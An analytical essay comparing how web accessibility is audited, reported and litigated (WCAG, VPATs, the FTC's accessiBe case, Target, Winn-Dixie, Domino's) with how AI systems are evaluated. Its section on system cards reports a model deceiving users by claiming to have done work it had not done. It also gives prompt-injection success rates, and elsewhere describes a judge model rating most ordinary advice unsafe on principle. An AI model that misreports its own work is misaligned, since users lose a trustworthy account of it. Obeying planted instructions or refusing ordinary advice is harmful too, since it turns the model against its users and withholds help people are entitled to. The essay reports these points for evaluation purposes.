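The web designer Matthias Ott suspects that a statistician would call the latest rise normal variation (Ott, 2026, *This, Still Not for Everyone*). In a sample of a million pages, chance could explain a change of a few hundredths of a percentage point, but the rise was 1.1 points. The list of top sites changes from year to year, however, so part of the rise may come from changes in the list rather than from sites getting worse. WebAIM's *Tolerating Inaccessibility* treats the rise as a real setback. The 2026 figure is almost the same as the 2024 figure.

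The count also provides a little of the evidence that both sides lacked in the dispute over the Title II deadlines. WebAIM (2025) found an average of 19.6 detected errors per page on 1,967 .gov home pages, against 51 across all the home pages it tested. Governments did better than most, but .gov addresses include federal agencies, and a home page is weak evidence about a county's forms and PDF files. Across all sites, six types of error made up 96 percent of the total. The most widespread was low contrast, found on 79 percent of home pages, so much of the count depends on the contrast formula, some of whose results are disputed.

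### Conforming pages and blind users' problems

An audit that catches every failure of WCAG may still miss much of what stops people from using a site. Power, Freire and colleagues (2012), in *Guidelines are Only Half of the Story*, asked 32 blind people to do everyday tasks, such as booking concert tickets or finding out about council tax, on 16 websites. Ten people tried each site. They talked aloud as they worked and rated how severe each problem was. The researchers then checked whether any WCAG 2.0 criterion covered the problem and, if so, whether the page met it.

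The participants ran into 1,383 problems. WCAG 2.0 covered 50.4 percent of them, but 8.4 percent of all the problems occurred on pages that had met the relevant criterion. Full conformance could therefore have removed at most 42 percent of the problems. The sites had met the criterion on link text in 41 of the 117 cases in which people could not tell where a link led. The most common problems that WCAG did not cover were information in an unexpected place (99 problems) and information missing from the page where people expected it (88).

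Some accessibility specialists would call those last two groups bad design that annoys everyone, rather than barriers to disabled people. Power and colleagues replied that blind people rate the problems they share with sighted people as more severe. That is plausible, since a sighted person can glance over a page and leave, while someone with a screen reader may have to listen to much of it first. The reply is a strong one under a law that promises equal access, but an auditor could hardly apply a criterion such as "put information where people expect it".

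Conforming sites did not have significantly fewer problems than the others. This result is weaker than it sounds, because the researchers searched widely but found only one site at Level AA and one at Level AAA, and they audited only home pages. Sites that broke more criteria did tend to cause more problems for each user (a correlation of 0.54). At the site whose home page met Level AAA, the ten participants still encountered 51 problems and rated six of them catastrophic. At Ticketmaster, which broke 35 criteria, the participants encountered 198 problems.

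### AI models that are right most of the time

A web page usually gives the same result each time an auditor checks it with the same software, but a language model may answer the same question correctly five times and wrongly the sixth. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), who work at Google, measured this inconsistency by putting each of 544 questions to 18 models six times. The questions are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They come in 136 families of four, which test the same skill with small changes.

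On a single try, the five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of the questions correctly. A stricter measure calculated how often a model would get all four questions in a family right four times each, or 16 correct answers in a row. By that measure the same five models averaged 85.8 percent. The gaps between models also grew. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try and 29.4 points behind on the stricter measure, partly because its refusals counted as failures. A company that has to state its system's accuracy, as Article 15 of the AI Act requires, could truthfully give 97 percent or 86 percent, depending on which measure it used.

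The figures would be much worse if each answer were independent. GPT-6.2 Astra was right 97.8 percent of the time, so with independent answers it would have scored only 70 percent (0.978 to the power 16), but it scored 92.4 percent. Its mistakes were concentrated on a few questions that it got wrong nearly every time, much as a website's faults are in a few templates. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model missed on all six tries.

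A tester who runs 100 prompts 30 times each has 3,000 results. But if each prompt either always works or always fails, there are only 100 independent trials, and the upper limit on the failure rate after a clean run is 3 percent, not 0.1 percent. Changing the prompt gives more information than repeating it. In one family of four spatial puzzles, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, while the other three caused few errors. Among the 12 best models, most families with any errors had them on only one of the four questions.

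These percentages do not apply to ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong. That makes the set harder for models than a random set of easy questions. People answered the first question of each family correctly 90.8 percent of the time, after the researchers had removed the families that too many people got wrong. The questions were not about safety, but the results are evidence about consistency, which a safeguard needs as much as a counting skill does.

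### Deciding whether an answer is harmful

People often disagree about whether an AI's answer to a worried teenager is harmful, whereas the right number of steaming mugs is not in dispute. A safety test needs someone to decide, and developers usually have another language model, the judge, make most of these decisions. They then check a small sample of its verdicts against people's.

Raw agreement between graders can mislead. Suppose two graders each call 95 percent of answers safe, at random. They will agree 90.5 percent of the time (0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05) without having read anything. Researchers therefore report a corrected figure. Cohen's kappa, the most common one, is

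kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. If the two graders agreed 92 percent of the time, their kappa would be about 0.16.

Four studies from 2026 report both figures. In *EUDAIMONIA*, six people and an AI judge decided whether 90 replies broke a particular rule that they had in front of them. *Single Canonical Prompts* compared two AI judges on whether a model had given usable help with a harmful request. In *MHSafeEval*, two mental health experts and an AI judge assessed 100 counselling dialogues. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues) compared six AI judges on responses to requests about violence, crime and similar subjects, and on answers that gave advice or made decisions in fields such as finance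 and hiring. That study used Krippendorff's alpha, which is related to kappa but can handle more than two graders.

| Study | Judgement | Graders | Raw agreement | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *EUDAIMONIA* | Reply breaks a given rule | Two people | 88.9% | 0.76 |
| *EUDAIMONIA* | Reply breaks a given rule | Person and AI | 86.7% | 0.71 |
| *Single Canonical Prompts* | Reply gives usable harmful help | Two AIs | 95.2% | 0.67 |
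| Vishnubhotla and colleagues | Reply on violence or crime is safe | Six AIs | 92% | 0.60 |
| *MHSafeEval* | Counselling reply is harmful | Expert and AI | 78–87% | 0.33–0.39 |
| Vishnubhotla and colleagues | Advice or decision is safe | Six AIs | 74% | −0.04 |

Graders agree well when they have a specific rule or an obvious harm to look for, but much less when asked whether advice is safe. One of the six judges, Claude Haiku 4.5, rated most of the advice unsafe on the ground that a language model should not give such advice at all, while other judges rated most of it safe. Nobody had told them which view was right, so this disagreement reflects the vagueness of "safe" more than a technical defect. Other inconsistencies are harder to explain this way. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash rated the Hindi version of one answer unsafe because it lacked warnings, but rated the English original safe although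 it lacked them too. All six judges are older or smaller models than the best now available. The best models may be more consistent, but they would still have no definition of "safe" to apply.

AI judges often agree with people about as well as people agree with one another. In *Chain of Risk* (2026), two AI judges and three people graded 80 examples. The AI judges matched people's scores on the final answers 87 percent of the time, and the people matched each other's 84 percent of the time. That makes an AI judge a reasonable substitute for one person, but where people disagree a lot, matching them is a low standard. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) had 27 clinicians rate how concerning a chatbot's behaviour was. The correlation was 0.41 between two clinicians and 0.49 between a clinician and the AI judge. If the clinicians' differences were only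 random noise around a shared opinion, a judge that tracked that opinion perfectly would have a correlation of about 0.64 with a clinician, the square root of 0.41.

Experts may disagree because they approach the work differently. For *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three certified psychiatrists followed the same instructions to rate 360 AI answers to invented mental health messages on eight factors. Reliability ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 across the factors, where 1 is perfect and researchers usually want at least 0.40. The psychiatrists agreed least on suicide and self-harm. Some were consistently stricter than others, by as much as 1.69 points on a five-point scale. In interviews, each explained their ratings with a coherent approach. One put safety first, another keeping the patient engaged, and the third the patient's culture. Averaging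 their scores would give a number that represents none of these approaches. With only three raters, the study cannot establish how common each approach is, but it shows that more training on the same instructions need not produce agreement. Someone with authority would have to decide which approach the test should follow.

An imperfect grader also makes failures hard to count. Suppose a model gives 3,000 answers, three of them harmful, and the grader catches 80 percent of harmful answers but also flags 1 percent of harmless ones. It will flag about 32 answers, of which two or three are harmful. People then have to read all 32 and decide which are harmful, and if the subject is suicide, they may disagree, as the psychiatrists did. A company that reports no failures in 3,000 trials should also report how many answers the grader flagged, who overruled it, and how often it caught harmful answers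 that the testers had planted.

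## Reporting partial compliance without overclaiming

An audit of a large website rarely ends in a clean pass, so the owner has to report that most of the site works and some of it doesn't. Owners mostly use one of three forms: the conformance claim that W3C defines, the supplier's report that buyers ask for in US purchasing, and the accessibility statement that EU law requires of public bodies. A library might fill them in like this:

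| Form | Main reader | A filled-in line |
|---|---|---|
| W3C conformance claim | Anyone | On 1 March 2027, the 40 pages of the children's section conform to WCAG 2.1 at Level AA. They rely on HTML and CSS. |
| W3C statement of partial conformance | Anyone | The book pages do not conform, but would conform at Level AA without the readers' reviews. |
| Supplier's report (VPAT) | Buyers | 1.1.1 Non-text Content: Partially Supports. Charts of loans have no text alternative. |
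| EU accessibility statement | Visitors | This website is partially compliant. Keyboard users cannot reach every field of the login form. |

### W3C's conformance claim

ADA Compliance Pros quotes a passage of WCAG 2.2 that lets authors conform without making a conformance claim. Those who do make a claim have to give the date, the version and level of WCAG, the pages covered and the technologies those pages depend on. The date matters because a new colour scheme can make the claim false, as the Bureau of Internet Accessibility explains in *What to Know Before Writing a WCAG Conformance Claim*.

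A conformance claim cannot include a page that fails because of the owner's own faults. If one button on a library's opening-hours page has no accessible name, the library has to fix it or leave the page out of the claim. A statement of partial conformance is mainly for outsiders' content, such as readers' reviews. ADA Compliance Pros warns against confusing this statement, which governs what an owner may claim, with Title II, which governs what a public body must repair. Title II exempts reviews that members of the public post, so a county library can leave them alone even though their faults stop the page from conforming. It does not exempt a payment form that a company runs for the library under contract.

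For audits that check only a sample of pages, W3C offers an optional evaluation statement that reports the outcome without claiming that the whole site conforms. Companies that sell single components, such as a date picker, also have reason to want to claim conformance for them. In a post on hidde.blog, the accessibility specialist Hidde de Vries argues against allowing this, because salespeople could too easily promise more than a component can deliver. A date picker that works perfectly on its own can still be on a page that nobody can use with a keyboard.

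### The supplier's report

US agencies and universities often ask software suppliers for a completed VPAT, or Voluntary Product Accessibility Template, which is owned by a trade association, the Information Technology Industry Council. The template has a row for each criterion, with columns for a rating and remarks. The Astrophysics Data System, a search service for scientific papers, publishes a similar report that compares two versions of its interface. One version fully supports criterion 1.1.1, and the other, SciX, supports it only partially. The remark reads "Vector images for metrics missing alt text."

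ITI (2025) recommends definitions for the template's ratings but lets suppliers change them if they disclose the change. Under the recommended definitions, "Partially Supports" means that some functionality fails the criterion, and "Does Not Support" means that most of it does. The benefits form with the unreachable submit button would therefore get "Partially Supports" for keyboard access, as would a form with one awkward link in the footer, so the remarks need to explain how serious the failure is.

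"Supports" has a different weakness. It means that the product has at least one way of meeting the criterion "without known defects", so a supplier who tests less can truthfully report better results. Buyers therefore need to know how the supplier tested. Adobe (2025) states in its report on Workfront, a project management product, that its testers used automated tools and also inspected by hand the information that the product passes to assistive software. The Washington Post's (2026) report bears the name of the accessibility company Level Access. An outside tester has less reason to overlook defects than the product's own developers do, but it still has some because the supplier is its client.

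### The EU accessibility statement

*Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2018/1523* (2018) provides a model accessibility statement for public bodies. The body declares its site fully compliant, partially compliant or non-compliant, where "partially" means that it meets most of the requirements. It then lists the inaccessible content and says whether each item breaks the rules, would be a disproportionate burden to fix, or is not covered by the law. The body also gives the date, the method of assessment and a contact for complaints.

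The list of problems is more useful than the compliance status, which is as broad as the middle band of France's score. A visitor who reads that the login form doesn't fully work by keyboard knows what to expect and whom to contact. Neither W3C's claim nor the supplier's report is written directly for visitors.

The European Commission describes its main website as partially compliant. It last tested the site on 25 October 2024 and last reviewed its accessibility statement on 28 July 2026. Because the Commission publishes both dates, readers can see that the review did not include a new test. Publishing only the review date would make the test results look 21 months newer than they are.

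### How accurate self-reports are

The evidence on accuracy is limited. In 2015 the librarian Laura DeLancey compared suppliers' reports on library databases with the results of automated tests, and the two conflicted in a substantial minority of cases. Since software detects only about a quarter of possible failures, a fuller test would probably have found more conflicts. The UK government's monitoring team reported in 2021 that most public bodies' accessibility statements were deficient when it first checked them, and that most were acceptable after it contacted the owners. That result concerns whether the statements met the legal requirements, which is easier to check than whether they listed every serious fault, but it suggests that owners take more care when they expect someone to read what they publish.

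### The false certificate

Some companies sold website owners a much simpler report, that their site conformed. Sellers have marketed accessibility overlays, which are scripts that owners add to their websites, as an automatic way to make a site accessible. The best-documented case is accessiBe, an Israeli company with a New York office, whose overlay accessWidget cost $490 a year for sites with under 1,000 pages.

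In its *Complaint*, the US Federal Trade Commission accused accessiBe of deceptive advertising. According to the complaint, accessiBe told customers that one line of code would immediately meet 30 percent of WCAG's requirements, and that its AI would handle the other 70 percent within 48 hours and then rescan the site daily to keep it compliant. In one video, the former chief executive put the split at 20 and 80. The company also paid for reviews that looked independent, including $1,900 for one on Webdesigner Depot, which disclosed the relationship only after readers complained.

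The FTC based its case on manual tests of sites that used the overlay. Testers found images of filet mignon and bison with the text alternative "Brown bread on white ceramic plate" or "gluten-free item". A screen reader announced a five-star rating as a "previous" button, and read a 20 percent down payment in a mortgage calculator as "text". Some reservation forms trapped keyboard users, who could not move from one month to the next. The overlay did not repair PDF files, audio, video, or pages on other companies' domains, where customers sometimes had to go to pay.

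The complaint describes these faults as occurring "in a number of instances" and does not give the number of sites tested. One failing site is enough to disprove a promise about any website, but this evidence is not enough to estimate how often the overlay fails, or whether it helps some visitors on a typical site. The FTC's most damaging allegation is that accessiBe's own testers had found errors on nearly all the sites they checked by hand.

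The FTC announced a settlement of the case in January 2025 and made it final on 21 April. Under the FTC's *Decision and Order*, accessiBe paid $1 million without admitting the allegations. For 20 years it may not claim that an automated product can make any site conform to WCAG, or keep it conforming, unless it has competent and reliable evidence, meaning tests by qualified people using methods that their profession accepts. accessiBe must also tell customers before they pay that the overlay does not repair other companies' domains. Two commissioners supported the case but took no position on whether a site's owner has to make those domains accessible (Ferguson, 2025, *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*).

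Accessible Web, another company in the field, asked for a larger payment. The FTC (2025) replied that the order as a whole provided comprehensive relief. The required payment equals about 2,040 yearly subscriptions at the standard price, while accessiBe says it has tens of thousands of customers and partners. The restriction on future claims may matter more, because the FTC put the maximum penalty for each violation of a final order at $51,744.

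In its *FTC Settlement Statement*, accessiBe strongly disagreed with the allegations and attributed them largely to outdated information from 2019 to 2022 and to flawed testing, citing internal reviews and an unnamed expert. In *Our response to the FTC settlement*, the company wrote that the allegations focused on the disclosure of endorsements and on caveats to its WCAG claims. That understates the first count, which accuses the company of making false or unsubstantiated claims about what the product could do.

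The company also pointed out, correctly, that the FTC had not challenged its ability to make sites comply with the ADA. But Title III has no technical standard for websites, so nobody can test a claim of ADA compliance the way the FTC tested the WCAG claim. A seller who switches from "conforms to WCAG" to "complies with the ADA" replaces a claim a tester can disprove with one only a court can settle. The order partly addresses this problem by requiring evidence for any claim about the product's benefits or performance.

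Customers have also complained. Bloomsybox, an online flower shop, subscribed to an overlay from another seller, UserWay, in July 2023. That December a disabled person sued the shop, and the shop then sued UserWay, according to LFLegal (2025), the website of the disability rights lawyer Lainey Feingold.

### Counting the sued sites that had overlays

Three publishers counted how many of the websites sued over accessibility in 2025 already had an overlay. EcomBack (2026) searched federal and state court records for the whole year. UsableNet's *2025 Year-End Digital Accessibility Lawsuit Report* covers federal courts and some state courts, and includes cases about apps and video. Accessibility.com's *2025 Website Accessibility Lawsuit Recap* includes only cases its researchers could verify. In *Who gets sued* (2026), David LoPresti of ADA Compliance Pros compares EcomBack's results with others.

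| Publisher | Cases in 2025 | Cases with an overlay | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| EcomBack | 3,948 | 983 | 24.9% |
| UsableNet | 5,114 | 1,416 | 27.7% |
| *2025 Website Accessibility Lawsuit Recap* | 1,432 | About 530 | 37% |

UsableNet's total for overlays is the sum of its monthly figures. Adding the rows together could count the same lawsuit more than once. EcomBack and UsableNet sell accessibility services that compete with overlays, so they have an interest in a high count.

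All three shares are far above the 2 percent of websites that use overlays (Web Almanac, 2025). These figures don't show that an overlay makes a lawsuit more than ten times as likely, because most defendants are online shops and restaurants, and owners in businesses that attract lawsuits have more reason to buy protection. Some bought it after an earlier lawsuit. UsableNet counted 1,427 cases against companies that had already been sued. To measure the effect of an overlay, researchers would have to compare similar shops with and without one. The counts do disprove the promise that an owner with an overlay is safe from being sued.

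### AI system cards

AI developers publish a system card or model card with most major models, describing the tests they ran and what they found. Many of these cards list known failures in more detail than any of the web forms. In the GPT-5 system card (August 2025), OpenAI reported how often the model deceived users, for example by claiming to have done work it had not done. On conversations resembling real use, an automated monitor flagged 2.1 percent of the answers GPT-5 gave after reasoning, compared with 4.8 percent for an earlier model, o3.

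Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) includes tests of prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text to make a model act against its instructions. On a benchmark of strong attacks by the security company Gray Swan, attackers succeeded 4.7 percent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 percent within ten attempts and 63 percent within 100. If each attempt independently had a 4.7 percent chance of success, the figure for 100 attempts would be 1 − 0.953¹⁰⁰, or about 99 percent. The lower actual figure suggests that the model consistently resisted some kinds of attack and was much weaker against others.

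A website owner can name the login form that is faulty and warn visitors about it, but a fault in a model is usually a tendency, and its frequency depends on who is using the model and how hard they try. An honest entry in an AI report therefore needs the failure rate, the number of attempts and the test. An entry might read, "Prompt injection: known failure. Attackers succeed in about 5 percent of first attempts and 63 percent of cases within 100 attempts (Gray Swan benchmark, November 2025)." Publishing only the first figure would be accurate but would mislead a customer whose system faces determined attackers.

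| Form | Known failures | Scope | Test conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| W3C claim | No place for the owner's own | Listed pages | Date and technologies |
| VPAT | For each criterion | One product version | Methods, in varying detail |
| EU statement | Listed individually | One website or app | Method and date |
| AI system card | Those the developer tests for and reports | One model or family | Often detailed, but different for each test |
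| SB 53 report | No itemised list required | One model, with its intended uses | Summary of risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators |

The web forms have one large advantage, a shared list of criteria. If a supplier leaves the row for captions blank, readers can see the gap. An AI developer chooses which dangers its system card covers, so a reader may not notice that a test is missing. Developers also choose whether and when to publish. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model.

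California's SB 53 requires a report with each new frontier model, but developers still choose most of the tests. Under the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, developers of the most capable models send a fuller report to the Commission's AI Office and publish a summary only where it is needed to manage the risks. Regulators could combine the detail of system cards with the VPAT's fixed rows by agreeing on a short list of rows that every developer must fill in, even if the entry is "not tested". WCAG 3's draft reporting tiers, the closest W3C has come to a vocabulary for results above and below a pass, also depend on a shared list of requirements.

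### Penalties for false claims about AI safety

The accessiBe case was also about AI. When the FTC announced it, Samuel Levine, then its consumer protection director, said that overstating a product's AI capabilities without adequate evidence was deceptive. About five weeks earlier, the FTC had settled a case about physical safety with Evolv Technologies, which sold AI-based scanners to schools. The FTC alleged that Evolv had exaggerated the scanners' ability to detect weapons and ignore harmless objects. The settlement let some schools cancel their contracts.

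In September 2024 the Texas attorney general settled with Pieces Technologies, whose software summarised patients' records for hospitals. The company had advertised a severe error rate below one in 100,000. To support that figure with tests that found no severe errors, it would have needed about 300,000 summaries and reviewers who would have noticed such an error. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty, but agreed to explain how it defined and calculated such figures, or to have an independent auditor check them.

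SB 53 applies a similar prohibition to the developers of the largest models. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but the law exempts statements that are reasonable and made in good faith. Judging good faith requires knowing what the developer's own tests had found. Lawmakers could copy a provision of the accessiBe order that requires the company to keep, for five years after it last makes a claim, every test and complaint that contradicts the claim.

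## Judging an undefined duty in court

The FTC could test accessiBe's promise against WCAG because the promise named WCAG. A blind customer who sues a shop over its website usually relies on Title III, which requires "full and equal enjoyment" of what a business offers and has no technical standard for websites. Judges have ruled on such cases since 2006, but they have rarely had to decide when a site is accessible enough, because the plaintiffs could usually name something they had tried and failed to do.

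### Target

The National Federation of the Blind and Bruce Sexton, a blind student, sued the retailer Target in California in February 2006. According to Out-Law News, they alleged, among other faults, that images on Target.com had no text alternatives and that nobody could complete a purchase without a mouse. Target replied that the ADA covered its shops and not its website. In September 2006 Judge Marilyn Hall Patel dismissed only the claims about online services that had no connection to Target's shops and let the rest of the case continue. WebAIM's *Target.com lawsuit moves forward* quotes her as relying on the "ordinary meaning" of the Act, which bars a place from discriminating in any goods or services it provides.

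The National Federation of the Blind had also asked for an immediate order to repair the site. In its reply brief, the Federation called the steps needed to make the site "at least minimally accessible" simple and clear. Patel refused because, as Internet Library explains, the two sides disagreed about whether the site was inaccessible. The Federation had an accessibility expert who had examined the site's faults, while Target had three blind people who said they had used screen readers to find and buy products.

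Both sides' evidence could have been true, because a practised screen-reader user can get through a site with many faults. W3C's working group found in 2026 that a site meeting only 19 of 55 criteria did much better in tests with disabled users. The Federation needed facts that clearly favoured it to win an order before trial, and because three shoppers had succeeded, it didn't have them.

Target had already made its site more accessible by October 2007, when Patel allowed the Federation to sue on behalf of blind people as a class, according to MPR News' *Lawsuit over Target Web site's accessibility can move forward* (2007). The National Federation of the Blind (2008) announced a settlement the following August, before any judge had decided whether the site had been inaccessible. Target paid $6 million into a fund for blind Californians and agreed to let the Federation monitor the site for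 three years.

### Winn-Dixie

The first full trial over a website under Title III took place in Florida in 2017. According to Bloomberg Law's *Winn-Dixie Web Access ADA Case Brought by Blind Shopper Vacated* (2021), Juan Carlos Gil had sued the grocery chain Winn-Dixie in 2016 because its site did not work with his screen reader and he could not refill his prescriptions there. The site did not sell groceries, but sighted customers could use it to order refills and put coupons on their loyalty cards. Gil could do both in the shop, but at the pharmacy counter he had to ask for his medicines aloud without knowing who was listening.

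Judge Robert Scola ruled for Gil, reasoning that the website was a gateway to the shops. Winn-Dixie had set aside $250,000 for repairs, and Gil's expert thought they would cost $37,000. Scola considered even the higher figure small beside the roughly $7 million the company had spent remaking the site for a new loyalty programme.

In April 2021 an appeals court reversed this decision by two votes to one. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Website Accessibility Alert* (2021) explains that the majority found no websites in Title III's list of public accommodations. According to the Southeast ADA Center's summary, the majority also held that the site was not an "intangible barrier" to the shops. Gil had shopped at Winn-Dixie for years and could still do so.

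The trial judge and the appeals judges agreed about what had happened to Gil but disagreed about what "equal" access means. Gil had equal access if the test is whether a blind man can buy food and medicine at Winn-Dixie, but not if the test is whether he can use the services that Winn-Dixie gives its other customers, including a private way to order medicine. The dissenting judge relied on the second reading, which fits the statute better because Title III covers "privileges" and "advantages" as well as goods.

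The three-year injunction against Winn-Dixie expired while the appeal was pending. In December 2021 the appeals court therefore decided that nothing was left to dispute, withdrew its own ruling and, according to JD Supra, cancelled the trial judgment. US courts still differ on which websites Title III covers. According to Perkins Coie, some require a connection between the site and a physical location, while others apply the law to any business website. An online shop with no premises may therefore owe the duty in Boston but not in San Francisco.

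### Domino's and the fair-notice argument

Guillermo Robles, who is blind, tried at least twice to order a customised pizza from a nearby Domino's through its website or app, but his screen reader could not read them. He sued in September 2016, asking for damages and an order that Domino's make its website and app conform to WCAG 2.0.

Domino's answered that the suit violated its right to due process under the US Constitution, which includes fair notice of what the law requires. Anyone subject to an open-ended duty might make the same argument. The Justice Department had announced in 2010 that it would explain what accessible websites involved, but seven years later it had not done so. The trial judge agreed that it would be unfair to hold Domino's to WCAG 2.0 without such guidance, and dismissed the case until the Department acted. Nine months later the Department withdrew its plans, so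 Robles might have waited indefinitely.

The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, revived the case in January 2019. Judge John Owens (2019) wrote the opinion in *Guillermo Robles v. Dominos Pizza LLC* for all three judges and addressed the company's argument in two parts.

The first part was that Robles wanted to punish Domino's for failing to meet WCAG, a set of private guidelines that no law had imposed on it. Owens replied that Robles had sued over a breach of the ADA. WCAG would matter only if he won, as something the judge could then order Domino's to follow. Domino's had relied on an earlier case about AMC, a cinema chain. In that case, the same appeals court had overturned an order to rebuild cinemas because some of them were older than the government's reading of an unclear rule on wheelchair seating. Owens found three differences:

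- AMC could not have known how to build those cinemas, but Domino's did not claim that its website predated 1996, when the Justice Department first took the position that the ADA applies to websites.
- Courts had disagreed about what the cinema rule meant, whereas the words Robles relied on were "flexible, but not ambiguous".
- The AMC decision limited what a court could order and left the finding of liability alone. Robles's case had not yet reached either stage.

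Domino's also argued that nobody had told it specifically what to do. Owens accepted that the company had reason to want guidelines, but wrote that the Constitution entitled it to notice of its duty, "not a blueprint for compliance". A law is unconstitutionally vague if it sets no standard of conduct at all, but an imprecise standard is acceptable if people can understand it. Courts tolerate more imprecision in laws about business, because companies can be expected to look up the law before they act. The ADA had required full and equal enjoyment since 1990, and Owens quoted another judge's remark that the law's flexibility was "a feature, not a bug". Owens's court had already held that a missing regulation does not cancel a duty in a statute, when the Californian city of Lomita argued that it did not have to provide accessible street parking because no regulation described it.

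The trial judge had wanted to wait for the Justice Department's expertise. Owens thought this was unnecessary because judges interpret words such as "equal" and "effective" all the time and can hear experts on technical points.

The reasoning is convincing for Domino's, because a site on which a blind customer cannot order a pizza does not provide "full and equal enjoyment" on any sensible reading. It is much less help to a company whose site works but has sixty small faults. That company can choose how to comply, but the flexible standard doesn't specify when it has done so. Domino's had combined these two complaints, and the court needed to answer only the first to send the case back for trial. The Justice Department itself made a similar complaint about notice in 2026, when it delayed the Title II deadlines.

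Domino's asked the Supreme Court to take the case, and the Court refused in a single line (*Domino's Pizza, LLC v. Robles*, 2019). The refusal left the ruling in force in the western states without endorsing it for the rest of the country.

### What the trial court decided

After the case returned to a trial court, Judge Jesus Bernal ruled in June 2021. Robles won his claim about the website because he could not order a pizza with a screen reader, according to Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *California Federal Court Holds Domino's Website Violates the ADA* (2021). The accessibility company TPGi notes that no expert, including the one Domino's had hired, could vouch for the site's accessibility. The evidence about the app was less clear, so Bernal left that claim for a trial.

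After Robles sued, Domino's added a telephone number to its site for people who use screen readers. The appeals court had said that having a number proved nothing without evidence of how well it worked. By 2021 Bernal had evidence that Robles had at least twice hung up after waiting more than 45 minutes. Bernal thought that nobody who had been on hold with customer service, "especially when hungry", would accept this in place of a website. PMQ, a pizza trade magazine, reported the rejection of the phone line as one of the ruling's main points.

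Bernal ordered Domino's to make its website comply with WCAG 2.0. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner reports that Robles received a single award of $4,000 under California's Unruh Act, which allows at least that much in damages for each offence. The case had taken five years to reach this ruling, and the two sides settled the rest in 2022.

### The test, and where WCAG comes in

Courts that apply Title III to websites ask whether a disabled person gets full and equal access to what the business offers. The plaintiff must show that the site kept them from using a particular service as others do. The business can answer that it offers another, equally good way to get the service, or that repairs would be an undue burden or would fundamentally alter what it sells.

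WCAG serves as evidence in this inquiry. An expert who knows the criteria can quickly find a missing button name that helps explain why Robles could not complete an order with his screen reader. But failing a criterion is not itself a breach, as the Justice Department confirmed in September 2018. More than a hundred members of the House had asked it to declare private suits over websites unfair until it issued a rule. In its reply to Representative Ted Budd, the Department declined and repeated that the ADA covers business websites. It added that businesses have flexibility in how they comply, and that failing a voluntary technical standard "does not necessarily indicate noncompliance with the ADA".

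This distinction helped a winery in 2022. Andres Gomez, who is blind, sued Trinitas Cellars in Napa, California, and listed faults on its website that failed WCAG. The judge dismissed the case because Gomez had not shown how the faults kept him from the goods and services of the winery itself. Robles might have lost in the same way if he had sued with a printout from an automated checker and no failed order.

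The test's advantage is that it measures whether people can use a site, not whether every page is free of errors. A benefits form would fail if keyboard users could not reach its submit button, but 400 badly described lines in a footer would not matter. A business cannot run the test in advance, because nobody can try every task with every disability and every screen reader, so a company that wants to avoid being sued aims to meet WCAG anyway. In *Digital Accessibility Under Title III of the ADA*, Sommerfield, Hill and colleagues observe that court orders and settlements cite WCAG even though the Justice Department never made it the rule for businesses.

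### Tolerances in orders and decrees

A court that finds a breach usually orders the company to conform to WCAG. Because conformance is all-or-nothing and every large site has faults, the company can then be held in contempt, which carries a harsher penalty than the original breach. Judges and lawyers deal with this by writing a tolerance for some faults into the order or into a consent decree, which is a settlement that a judge approves and can enforce.

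Scola's injunction required Winn-Dixie to run automated tests of its site every three months. If Gil thought the company had broken the order, he had to send it the details and give it 30 days to correct the fault before going back to court.

The tax company H&R Block agreed to a stricter decree in March 2014, after the Justice Department joined a suit by the National Federation of the Blind and two blind users. It had to conform to WCAG 2.0 at Level AA, appoint an accessibility coordinator, train its staff and pay for an outside consultant to evaluate the site every year. It also paid $45,000 to the two users and a $55,000 civil penalty. The Department's agreement with the online grocer Peapod that year required the company to repair new accessibility faults as quickly, and with as much effort, as it repaired an equivalent loss of function for its other customers. The clause sets no numerical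 standard, but if Peapod would fix a broken checkout for sighted shoppers within an hour, it has to fix a checkout that a screen reader cannot use within an hour too.

A much looser form of decree recurs in New York's federal courts. The owner breaches it only if an independent consultant finds that a person of average skill with a common screen reader cannot use some part of the site, and the owner is then given at least 90 days and fails to make reasonable efforts to repair it.

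All three approaches require the owner to repair each fault in time, rather than to keep the site free of faults, so the owner can finish the duty and prove it. A site can still have many open faults while its owner fully complies with the order. If a site acquires *r* new faults a week and each stays open for *t* weeks, it has about *r* × *t* open faults at any moment. A site that gains ten a week has about 43 open on an average day if each stays open for 30 days, and about 129 if each stays open for 90. The Winn-Dixie and New York repair periods also start only when somebody complains or a consultant reports, so faults that nobody notices do not count.

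### Counting the lawsuits

The law firm Seyfarth Shaw, which defends businesses, has counted website suits in federal courts since 2017. It finds them by searching descriptions of new cases for keywords, so it can miss a suit whose description lacks them.

| Year | Website accessibility suits in federal courts |
|---|---|
| 2017 | 814 |
| 2018 | 2,258 |
| 2019 | 2,256 |
| 2020 | 2,523 |
| 2021 | 2,895 |
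| 2022 | 3,255 |
| 2023 | 2,794 |
| 2024 | 2,452 |
| 2025 | 3,117 |

Level Access reports that the 2025 figure was 27 percent higher than the year before and that website cases made up 36 percent of all federal Title III suits. EcomBack and UsableNet published higher totals for 2025, mostly because they include state courts. None of these counts includes demand letters, which lawyers send to threaten a lawsuit and businesses pay to settle. Defence lawyers told Seyfarth Shaw that they handle many more demand letters than lawsuits.

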